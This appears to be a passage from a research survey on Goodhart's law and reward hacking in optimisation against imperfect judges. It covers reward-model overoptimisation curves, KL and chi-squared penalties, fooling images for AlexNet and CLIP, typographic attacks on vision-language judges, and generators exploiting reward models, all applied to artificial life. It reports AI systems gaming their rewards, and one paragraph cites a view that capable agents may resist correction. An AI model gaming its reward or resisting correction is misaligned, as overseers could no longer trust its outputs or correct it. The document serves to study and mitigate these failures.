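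They measured optimisation pressure by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the optimised distribution of answers and the starting one. This is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, taken over answers drawn from the new distribution. If a model used to give a certain group of answers a tenth of the time and now gives only those, in the same proportions relative to each other, every ratio is 10 and the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

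One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. That gives 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000, so sixty times as many candidates do not even double the divergence. The other method was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in the target:

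best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between methods and judges. The target rises at first, but the term with b eventually pulls it down. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The peak for reinforcement learning is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero about 2.7 times further out. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 candidates, and its gain returns to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million.

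The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimisation. Larger judges had a smaller b, and judges trained on more comparisons led to better results. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. The researchers attribute most of the eventual decline to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which answers move away from the judge's training data.

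If researchers retrain the judge k times on fresh human comparisons collected along the way, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of b d log k, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Zhang and colleagues' proposal to keep correcting the judge with human ratings should therefore help, but with diminishing returns, since each doubling of k adds the same amount.

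Later work has found the same general pattern, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes as consistent across training methods and model sizes. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also examined the effect of the amount of training data. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. In an idealised model with normally distributed targets, they prove that the gain can grow no faster than roughly the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. They also construct a set of comparisons, a judge and a starting distribution that achieve this rate.

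Their experiments support the theory's claim about data. The highest target value that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192, grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest judge, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so that judge's results hardly distinguish the two. Either way, the growth is slow. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40 per cent. The theory explains why the target first climbs in proportion to d and why the judge's data limits the climb, but it does not derive the fall beyond the peak.

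These curves do not transfer directly to an evolutionary search through simulation parameters. The 2022 study warns against using KL divergence to compare optimisers, because reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. A change can increase the divergence without affecting the score or the target, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. If a search settles on a single setting of continuous parameters, its divergence from the starting distribution is infinite, so d has no useful value.

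The small judges in the text experiments were trained on the starting model's own answers, so they were most reliable when optimisation began. CLIP was not trained on random settings of Particle Life, and its errors may be large from the first round. In an artificial life search, true quality might not rise at first, or it might rise for much longer than it did in the text experiments. Baid and colleagues' improved caterpillar is consistent with the rising part of such a curve, but two points are not enough to locate the peak.

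### What a penalty buys

People who train language models often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution, so the program maximises the average score minus a penalty weight times the KL divergence from that distribution. The exact solution, which Aouad and colleagues also used in their experiments, is to multiply each outcome's starting probability by exp(score / penalty weight) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

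Moving a small amount of probability from one outcome to another changes the average score in proportion to the difference between their scores. It changes the divergence in proportion to the difference between their log ratios, where an outcome's log ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. At the optimum no such move can help, so the score minus the penalty times the log ratio must be the same for every outcome. The log ratio therefore equals the score divided by the penalty, plus a constant, and exponentiating gives the formula.

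Consider a made-up substrate that produces smears with a score of 0, real caterpillars with a score of 2, and rare fakes with a score of 4. The formula gives these shares:

| Penalty | Smears | Caterpillars | Fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 53% | 43% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 58% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 3% | 97% |

As the penalty shrinks, caterpillars become more common and then nearly disappear. The judge preferred fakes all along, but they were so rare that it took strong pressure for them to win. (Researchers have also tested the formula on simulated robots with a visual judge.)

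A penalty thus delays the point at which rare errors take over, and an outcome that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The penalty does not correct the judge. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the target value reached at a given divergence. It acted like early stopping, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Heavy tails can also defeat the penalty. Moving 1 per cent of the probability onto a one-in-a-million outcome adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If the judge mistakenly gives that outcome a score of 1,000, the average score rises by 10. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, when scores are heavy-tailed, some policy always combines an arbitrarily high score with a small KL penalty and a low target. (A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.)

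### When to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated worlds made of grids, trees and random networks of states. For each world, they drew a random target reward, mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies that differed from the target by varying amounts, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The target reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rewards were random, so this figure does not estimate how often a foundation model's judgement would fail.

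Their explanation is geometric. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies fill a region with flat walls, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that region. The problem is like that of a walker who wants to go east (the target) but follows a compass bearing of 30 degrees, a little east of north (the proxy). At first, every step also takes the walker east. Then the walker hits a wall that runs from south-east to north-west, and can only make further progress on the bearing by sliding north-west along the wall, which leads back west. Each new wall brings a similar risk, which is smaller when the proxy's direction is close to the target's.

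This picture leads to a stopping rule for a researcher who knows an upper limit on the angle between proxy and target. The program stops as soon as the score rises so slowly, relative to how much the policy is changing, that some target within that angle could be falling. The rule prevented the target from falling in every experiment. On average it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world, because the program stops when the worst possible target could fall, even though most of the others would have kept improving.

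The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than the assumed limit. Nobody knows the angle between CLIP's score and what people find lifelike, and the parameters of a cellular automaton do not form a flat-walled region in which both measures are directions. An artificial life researcher who wants to stop at the right moment needs to measure the target in some other way during the search.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

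A well-chosen proxy may need no stopping rule. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the target. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the target.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it, but hackable if the robot can choose at random. That proxy gives 0.5 for cleaning only the attic half the time and 0 for always cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner gets 0.5 from the first and 1 from the second.

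Their main theorem generalises this. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities. On such a set, if neither reward is constant and the pair is unhackable, then both rewards rank all the policies identically. The theorem applies to the set of all policies that choose actions from fixed probabilities in each state. It also applies to the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best, so the result still holds when bad policies are ignored. The paper's abstract leaves out the case in which the two rankings agree, as if one of the rewards had to be constant.

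For a finite set of policies, by contrast, every target has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as the policies do not all behave identically. But recognising that proxy requires knowing how the target ranks the policies. The 262,144 Life-like rules are a finite set, but that gives no reason to think CLIP's novelty score is a safe proxy for anything. The main theorem doesn't show that the score is unsafe either, because its proof relies on rewards that add up over the states and actions a policy visits. Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since a search may never come across a pair of policies that the proxy and target rank differently.

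A weaker requirement is that the score correlates with the target under ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measures this correlation under a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and defines reward hacking as optimising the score in a way that leaves the target below the base policy's level. In the paper's traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes when cars drive normally. A program that maximised average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone behind them waited indefinitely.

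Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask how bad the target could be if the correlation is all that anyone knows. One can split the target into a part that follows the score and a remainder unrelated to it. If the score rises by s, the first part rises by r × s. The remainder may fall, but the distance from the base policy limits how far. With score and target in units of their standard deviations under the base policy, the result is:

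gain in target ≥ r s − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − s²)

Here χ² is another measure of distance. It is the average ratio of new to old frequency over what the optimised policy does, minus 1. It increases much more than KL divergence when the policy moves towards behaviour that used to be rare. Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a similar but looser bound.

This guarantee is very conservative for the best of 1,000 candidates. For best-of-n, χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1, which is about 499 here. In the opening example, where r is 0.71, the bound allows the target to fall by 13 standard deviations, but it actually rises by 2.29. Even with r = 0.99 and normally distributed scores, the guaranteed gain is only 0.09 standard deviations. Correlation on ordinary candidates therefore guarantees almost nothing about a winner chosen from a large sample. The actual result depends on the distribution of the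 errors.

χ² worked better as a penalty when Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in four simulated tasks with hand-written rewards and one language task. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the target, the true reward, below the base policy's level in all five. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy alone lowered it to −599. Adding a χ² penalty on the states and actions the policy reached gave −47.6. Penalising the choice of action at each step did not beat the base policy there, because slightly reducing the insulin dose at every step eventually leads to dangerous glucose levels. The same might happen in cellular automata, where the effects of a slight change to a rule can add up over hundreds of steps.

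Those figures use the best penalty strength for each task, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. Someone who cannot measure their real target would have to guess the strength. Liu and colleagues avoid this by training each policy against the worst target that fits the assumed correlation. In the same five tasks, their policies did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and about as well on the true reward. They still had to choose r, and they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose it.

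Neither guarantee covers behaviour that the base policy never produces. In artificial life the natural base is a set of random settings, and a person could rate a few hundred of them to estimate r. But random settings of Particle Life may never produce a caterpillar, and the purpose of the search is to find behaviour that random settings don't produce.

### Does a general limit on optimisation follow?

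*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a sweeping conclusion from the results on tails. The paper is about general-purpose AI, but most of its argument would apply to any search with an imperfect judge. Developers can't express everything they want in a formula, and training doesn't perfectly optimise the formula they write. The resulting error can grow in any of the many directions the formula doesn't constrain, so its tail is unlikely to be lighter than the target's. Strong Goodhart is therefore a "plausible default". Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

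Having many open directions does not establish that the error has a heavy tail. An error that is the sum of many small, independent mistakes tends towards a normal distribution, which has light tails. A heavy tail needs a few mistakes that can become enormous, or many that grow together. Either may happen, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves from 2022 show the target falling in practice. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions.

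The last step also has a gap, because researchers can notice the breaking point without being able to predict it. They can track a reference measure alongside the score and stop when the two diverge. Setting a limit beforehand doesn't avoid the problem, since nobody knows where the breaking point is. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but nobody can measure a margin from an unknown point. Karwowski and colleagues' rule gives a margin only because someone supplies the angle.

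Maier and colleagues answer that people may notice the problem too late. They expect capable AI agents to resist correction before anyone sees it, and they regard the loss of control as irreversible. If they are right, there is a serious case for caution in training such agents, but it depends on claims about agents as well as Goodhart's law. By contrast, the winner of a search through Particle Life settings cannot resist inspection, and if the caterpillar turns out to be a fake, the researcher has lost some computing time and can go back to an earlier round.

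## How the search space limits what can be exploited

However strongly it optimizes, a search can return only what its *encoding* can produce. The encoding is the recipe that turns a list of numbers into a picture or a simulation. CLIP can match an image to a prompt because the image contains the prompt's written words, so a search that controlled every pixel could score well on "caterpillar" by writing the word. A search in Particle Life can't exploit this weakness if no setting of the 42 numbers can spell "caterpillar".

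Nearly all the evidence on how encodings affect exploitation comes from still images. One experiment used a simulated robot arm, and none used an artificial life world.

### Pixels against patterns

The classic comparison comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which evolved pictures to get high scores from AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories such as "starfish" and "baseball". AlexNet gives each category a confidence score, and the scores add up to 100 per cent. The evolutionary program kept the highest-scoring picture so far for each category. At each step it mutated a copy of a random picture from this collection, and the copy replaced the saved picture in any category where it scored higher.

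The researchers ran this search with two encodings. The first started from random noise and stored each pixel's colour separately, which takes 196,608 numbers for a 256-by-256-pixel picture. The second stored a *compositional pattern-producing network*, a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Its building blocks include waves and bell curves, so its pictures tend to have stripes, symmetry and repeated motifs. For example, if the horizontal coordinate passes through a bell curve, the left half of the picture mirrors the right.

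Nguyen and colleagues write that they had hoped the pattern networks would produce recognisable images. There was good reason to expect this, because visitors to Picbreeder, which used the same encoding, had bred images that other people could name and that AlexNet often labelled similarly.

With free pixels, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 categories reached 99 per cent or more. Those pictures looked like television static. With pattern networks, the median reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median of 86.7 per cent on real photographs that it labels correctly. Most of these pictures were still unrecognisable to the researchers, who called them fooling images.

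The encoding that had worked well for people on Picbreeder therefore did not prevent exploitation when a classifier selected the images. It probably made exploitation easier, because the regular patterns it draws easily are also the features that AlexNet relied on. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements from such pictures, AlexNet's confidence often dropped slightly. A classifier only has to tell categories apart, so a feature unique to one category can produce a high score without the rest of the object.

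Cats and dogs were the hardest categories to fake. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have learned them better because its training data contained more cats and dogs than other things. They also suggest that having many similar breeds made faking harder, since a picture can't score highly as a Japanese spaniel if it scores nearly as highly as a Blenheim spaniel. ASAL's prompt score has no such competition between labels, because it measures only the match to one phrase.

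### What a longer search found

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated both searches, first at about their original length and then with 50,000 candidates per category for each encoding. These runs help to test whether AlexNet was hard to fool with noise, as the low median for free pixels might suggest. The paper also tested two newer classifiers: ResNet-50, which like AlexNet builds up its classification from small local filters, and ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design common in today's large models. The table gives the median confidence in per cent.

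| Classifier | Patterns, original length | Patterns, longer | Pixels, original length | Pixels, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8 | 99.2 | 25.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 81.8 | 28.7 | 79.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 99.5 |

The advantage of patterns disappeared on AlexNet and had never existed on ViT-B/16. This makes sense because a search that controls every pixel can produce any image a pattern network can draw at the same resolution. The larger space therefore already contained the high-scoring patterns, but the 2014 search was too short to find them or the many other pictures that score just as well.

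An encoding determines which of the judge's errors a search can reach and affects how soon it reaches them. Only the first effect is a real limit. If a search through a large substrate has found no fakes, the judge may be sound there, or the search may have been too short.

The search method also matters. Gupta and colleagues also started from a black canvas, changed one colour value of one pixel at a time, and kept each change that raised the model's confidence. With the same 50,000 candidates per category, this procedure raised ResNet-50's median confidence to 98.0 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for evolution from noise, while changing little more than 1 per cent of the picture.

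### Fooling more than one network

An image that fools one network by exploiting a quirk of that network should not fool another. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with images from pattern networks. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights gave the same top label to 64 per cent of the images, and both were at least 99 per cent confident about 6 per cent of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on the top label for 21 per cent of the images evolved on GoogLeNet and 17 per cent of those evolved on AlexNet. With 1,000 categories, two networks would agree by chance on about 0.1 per cent of images.

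A second network that took no part in the search would have exposed most of the fakes. If both networks guide the search, it can look for pictures that fool both. Nguyen and colleagues evolved pictures to raise the average confidence of three networks, and after 4,000 generations the median was 65.2 per cent. For 231 categories the average was at least 90 per cent, which requires a confidence of at least 70 per cent from each network. Two of the three had nearly the same design, though, so a more varied panel might have been harder to fool.

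### Teaching the judge about its mistakes

Another remedy is to train the judge on images that have fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the training data as a separate category, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and then evolved images to fool that network.

Adding fooling images to the training data hardly helped a network that reads handwritten digits. The first version gave unrecognisable images a median confidence of 99.99 per cent. The researchers repeated the cycle of generating fooling images and training on them until they had fifteen networks, by which time these images made up about a quarter of the training data. The median fell to between 70 and 80 per cent for two of the networks but was 99.15 per cent for the last.

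For photographs, one round of retraining cut the median from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The retraining worked only when the new category had about seven times as many images as an ordinary one. The researchers suspect that pattern-network images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits, since digits can also be a few plain strokes.

Retraining improved the network but also made it reject legitimate images. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling category. It had learned to reject the style of the encoding, even in pictures that people could name. Similarly, a judge trained on failed caterpillars from Particle Life might mark down everything that looks like Particle Life. If it marked everything down equally, scores would fall and the problem would seem solved, but the ranking would not change and the search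 would return the same winner. Adding examples of good caterpillars from the same substrate would presumably help the judge learn what separates the good from the bad.

Retraining was also less effective in the 2025 rerun. For pattern networks, the median fell only from 90.8 to 84.0 per cent on AlexNet and from 79.5 to 75.4 on ViT-B/16, and on ResNet-50 it rose from 51.6 to 60.1. Retraining clearly succeeded only for ResNet-50 against free pixels, where the median fell from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent, but the search that starts from a black canvas still reached 99.7 per cent there when Gupta and colleagues gave it three times as many tries. The weaker results may be due to more limited retraining, since Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each classifier, while Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole network.

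### The same search also draws recognisable things

A classifier's confidence can still be a useful guide. *Innovation Engines* (2015), a companion paper by the same three researchers, presented the combination of evolution, pattern networks and an image classifier as a way to automate creativity. Lehman, Risi and Clune report in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (2016) that many of the resulting images resembled real objects. An art exhibition at the University of Wyoming accepted a selection of them and gave it an award.

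The two papers are compatible. Even the paper on fooling images shows some pictures that resemble their category, such as a strawberry, a bagel and a chain-link fence, and notes that viewers can often see the resemblance once told the label. A reader's impression depends on which pictures are shown. The fooling paper does not report how many of its images outside viewers could name, so it provides no failure rate to apply to other searches.

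Lehman, Risi and Clune extended the method to solid objects. A pattern network set the density and colour of material at each point in space, a program drew the object from six angles, and a classifier gave a confidence for each picture. The object's score was the product of the six confidences. An object that gets 90 per cent from every angle scores 0.53, while one that gets 99 per cent from five angles and 1 per cent from the sixth scores less than 0.01. An object that fools the classifier from only one side therefore scores poorly. In a user study, people's ability to recognise an object was linked to the classifier's confidence in it.

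Requiring success from several angles narrows the search without excluding objects that look right from every side. The researchers also widened the search by letting evolution change the lighting and background colour. They reasoned that a classifier might recognise a fish only against blue, because fish in photographs are usually in water. This helps a good fish get the score it deserves, but it can also raise a bad fish's score without any change to the object.

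The nearest equivalent to a second angle in an artificial life search is a second starting state or another moment in the run. ASAL averages the match scores. Multiplying them or taking the lowest would further lower the score of a simulation that looks right only once.

### Newer judges

AlexNet's weakness persists in the judges that researchers use now, even though these learn from far more data and can match a picture to any phrase. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) describes single images that CLIP matches to many unrelated prompts. One such image scored higher than each of ten famous paintings on that painting's own title. It also scored highly on related phrases that the search had not used. Two later models of the same kind, BLIP and SigLIP, had the same weakness.

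Freiberger and colleagues link CLIP's vulnerability to fooling images to the way it embeds images and text. The two occupy somewhat separate regions of the space, so even a good match scores only about 0.3 out of a possible 1. This leaves a lot of room above the scores of real images, and a search that isn't restricted to natural images can find images that score in that range. When the researchers moved the two regions closer together, the old fooling images stopped working, but new ones made against the corrected model still outscored between about 40 and 60 per cent of the real images in the categories they targeted.

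They also compared three search spaces. When the search could change every pixel freely, its images beat the real paintings' CLIP scores by the widest margin. Images that had to stay fairly close to an existing picture came second, and this search worked poorly when only small changes were allowed. The narrowest margin came from searching the settings of an image generator, which limits the results to pictures the generator can draw. This order is consistent with narrower spaces containing weaker exploits. However, the generator search also had less information, because it used only CLIP's scores, while the other two could calculate which changes would raise them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the search space.

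*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Kumar and colleagues used CLIP and DINOv2. *SPOOK* found nearly blank images, with a scattering of coloured dots, that the networks placed close to a chosen target. OpenCLIP ranked the intended category first out of 1,000 for 94 per cent of these images, and DINOv3 did so for 86 per cent. The same number of dots in random places had no such effect.

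Cropping, blurring or compressing these fakes usually stopped them from fooling the network. They also rarely worked on another network, where at most 1.1 per cent ranked first, even when both networks were versions of OpenCLIP. The pattern-network images of 2014 had transferred between different designs about twenty times as often. This may be because a search over free pixels can fit the quirks of one network, while a pattern encoding pushes the search towards features that many networks share, such as stitching and buttons. If so, a second judge would catch most fakes from a very free substrate but miss more from a regular one. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this. For example, the 2014 networks were all trained on the same photographs.

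Changing the starting point from a white canvas to dense noise reduced the share of OpenCLIP images that ranked first from 94 to 0.1 per cent, with the same encoding, judge and number of tries.

### A robot arm that scribbled

The clearest case of a narrower search space preventing proxy failure is in *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (Cully and Demiris, 2018), where a simulated robot arm with eight joints learned to draw digits. The judge was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (here, two) and then tries to rebuild it. It had been trained on handwritten digits, so it should rebuild digits well and scribbles badly, and the search favoured drawings with a small rebuilding error. The autoencoder is a small network for a single task, not a foundation model, but the search used it in the same way.

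One version of the search set the arm's joint angles directly, with 40 to 120 numbers per drawing. The other used movements built up in layers, in which the arm first learned to reach points, then to join points into lines, and then to bend lines into arcs. In the top layer, a drawing consisted of a starting position, a line width and one to three arcs, which takes 6 to 12 numbers.

The layered search drew legible digits. The direct search drew 0 and 1 reasonably well, but its other digits looked like scribbles, even after twice as many generations. Yet the autoencoder gave the direct search better scores, both for its best drawing and on average, so choosing between the two encodings by score would have favoured the less legible one.

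Cully and Demiris judged legibility by eye, but the difference in their pictures is hard to miss. They suggest that the direct search had more freedom to produce the exact angles and crossings that the autoencoder responds to, whereas arcs rule out most jagged lines. Pattern networks also produce tidy images, but they gave AlexNet no such protection. A restriction therefore helps only if it removes more fakes than successes. Digits consist of arcs and lines, so the arc-and-line encoding suits them much better than it suits scribbles. The researchers knew this in advance and built some of the target into the encoding, so the result depended less on the judge's accuracy.

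### How free should a substrate be?

If artificial life researchers copied that solution and built a substrate out of caterpillar segments, they would get caterpillars but learn little about how caterpillars could arise from simple rules. Kumar and colleagues prefer substrates that "bake in as little information as possible" while allowing much to emerge. They dismiss the opposite extreme, a substrate of raw video pixels, which would expose the search to every error the judge can make about a picture.

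The same concern may explain why they left neural cellular automata out of their search for open-ended simulations. They suspected that these automata were "overly expressive" and might not produce meaningful structure. Earlier researchers had trained such automata to grow into a given picture, so the automata come fairly close to drawing whatever the score rewards. The nearly blank images suggest how this could go wrong with a novelty score. If a simulation could place coloured dots freely, it might move from one almost empty frame to another while the embeddings jumped between distant categories. It would then score very well, although a person would see only dots. Nobody has run such a search. Lenia and Boids were left out of the same experiment for nearly the opposite reason, as early trials hinted that novelty was hard to sustain in them.

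Kumar and colleagues used neural cellular automata for sequences of prompts because these automata are so expressive, and they reported no fooling images. The set-up may have helped, since each run began with a circle of random size in a random place. They also show one of the rules working from a different starting state. An exploit that needs particular dots in particular places would probably fail when the starting state changed.

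Particle Life is much more restrictive. Its pictures also consist of coloured dots, but the search can't position any of the 5,000 dots individually. It sets 42 numbers that affect whole types of particle, and the dots start in random positions. The search probably can't produce fakes that depend on exact placement, but it could still produce the kind that fooled AlexNet, because particles readily form clumps and bands. A row of coloured clumps might match "a caterpillar" for much the same reason that red stitching matched "baseball".

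Lenia lies between the two. The 3,072 numbers for its starting pattern are the colours of a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, so part of this substrate is a free-pixel encoding. The simulation then transforms the patch for 256 steps, which may erase any finely tuned dots or give the search another way to produce them. Slightly blurring the winning simulation's starting patch and running it again would show whether its score depends on such details.

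Some made-up scores show what is at stake in the choice. Suppose a researcher runs the same search in three substrates:

| Substrate | Score of best caterpillar | Score of best fake | The search returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | none possible | 0.24 | a fake |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.27 | a caterpillar |
| Wide | 0.33 | 0.45 | a fake |

The wide substrate contains the best caterpillar, but the search never returns it. The narrow substrate contains only weak fakes, so the search returns one of those. The search succeeds only in the medium substrate, where the winning score is lower than in the wide one, just as the layered robot arm scored lower than the arm that scribbled.

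A researcher who sees only the winning scores would choose the wide substrate. Trying several substrates and keeping the one with the highest score makes the substrate part of the search, which adds to the optimisation pressure. The number of particles in Particle Life is one such choice, because more particles could allow either better caterpillars or better fakes.

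## What image generators learn to exploit in vision-language judges

An image generator can draw almost anything, so training one to raise a judge's score resembles searching a very wide substrate. This training has a good chance of finding any weakness in the judge that an image can trigger. Nearly all the evidence here comes from still images, with one case from a robot task and none from artificial life.

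### How the training works

Most of these generators are diffusion models or close relatives, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture in small steps. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated the 50 steps as a series of moves with a single reward at the end, when a judge scores the finished picture. In each round, their program drew 256 pictures and changed the generator's weights in this direction:

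average over pictures of [ score × sum over steps of the gradient of log p(step) ]

Here p(step) is the probability that the generator gave to the step it took, and the gradient is the change in weights that raises this probability fastest. The program first rescaled each score by subtracting the average for the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. Training therefore makes the steps that produced a picture more likely if its score was above the average for its prompt, and less likely if it was below. The formula uses only the score, so a bad picture that the judge overrates is reinforced as much as a good picture with the same score.

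Black and colleagues scored how well a picture matched its prompt by asking LLaVA, a vision-language model, "what is happening in this image?". A language network then measured how closely the answer resembled the prompt. This worked well for prompts about animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes. At first, the generator never managed some of these, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", but it improved even on them because it could apply what it had learned from other animals.

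### Reading instead of looking

The same method went wrong when the prompts asked for a specific number of animals. The generator began to write text that loosely resembled the number, which LLaVA took as the count. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, the usual name for writing in a picture that misleads a network about what the picture shows. They don't report how often it happened.

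Writing in an ordinary photograph is good evidence of what the photograph shows, since a "bakery" sign usually hangs on a bakery. It stops being good evidence when the image generator is trained to raise the judge's score, because training can then change the writing too. Drawing exactly six turtles was probably hard for this generator, but drawing a few crude letters was easy, and even misspelt ones raised the score.

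Judges newer than LLaVA have the same weakness. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight vision-language models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on 500 generated pictures of animals, people, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. Writing the drawing instruction across a picture raised every judge's average scores in all five categories. Changing the judges' prompts helped only partly, and judges that compared two pictures side by side were also vulnerable. Larger models were not reliably safer, since GPT-4o-mini was sometimes less vulnerable than GPT-4o.

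Hwang and colleagues added the text by hand, so their test shows that the weakness exists but not that optimisation would find it. Optimisation against a vision-language judge can also work as intended. In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) steer each picture while it forms, without changing the generator's weights. The program repeatedly predicts the finished picture, gets a score for it and adjusts the unfinished picture to raise that score. Given the prompt "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", the method can produce a clock with its hands in the right place, which other methods struggled to do.

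*QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences against typographic attacks, still describes vision-language models as tending to treat text in a picture as evidence of what the picture shows. The weakness has therefore persisted beyond the judge in which it was first found, although Hwang and colleagues' results can't show how common it is in models released since. With little computation, a text detector could flag most pictures that exploit this weakness, unless the prompt asks for text.

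### Flaws that cost nothing

A generator can also get worse in ways that don't lower its judge's score. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues trained a generator called Janus-Pro against three judges separately. The first, HPS, is a version of CLIP trained further on human preferences between pictures. The second, Grounding DINO, is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third, ORM, is a vision-language model trained to decide whether a picture matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

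Some flaws depended on the judge. Training on HPS gave bright, oversaturated pictures that followed the prompt less well, and most measurements collapsed soon after step 1,200. The detector and ORM favoured plain scenes with the object in the middle, and these pictures lost visual appeal. Pictures from all four runs also had structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

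To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean and a faulty picture for the same prompt. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs and the faulty one higher in 94, which is little better than chance. For one prompt about shoes and a wooden chair, the detector gave both pictures 0.4, ORM gave both 1.0, and HPS scored the faulty one slightly higher.

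Hong and colleagues describe the generator as exploiting a loophole. The ties suggest something more like neglect, because a fault that leaves the score unchanged brings the generator no reward. Training favours changes that raise the score, and the score doesn't measure the other damage those changes do.

This also explains why combining judges helped only partly. The run with HPS and the detector improved more steadily, but its pictures were still oversaturated and faulty, since neither judge reliably detects a third arm. Hong and colleagues therefore built ArtifactReward, a judge for detecting such faults. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts, and the score was the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A program repeatedly reworded the question to separate clean from faulty examples, using only about 200 labelled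 pictures. ArtifactReward chose the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs.

They then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each score. The table gives GPT-4o's realism ratings of the results for generators with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Judge used in training | Small, judge alone | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large, judge alone | Large, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
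| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
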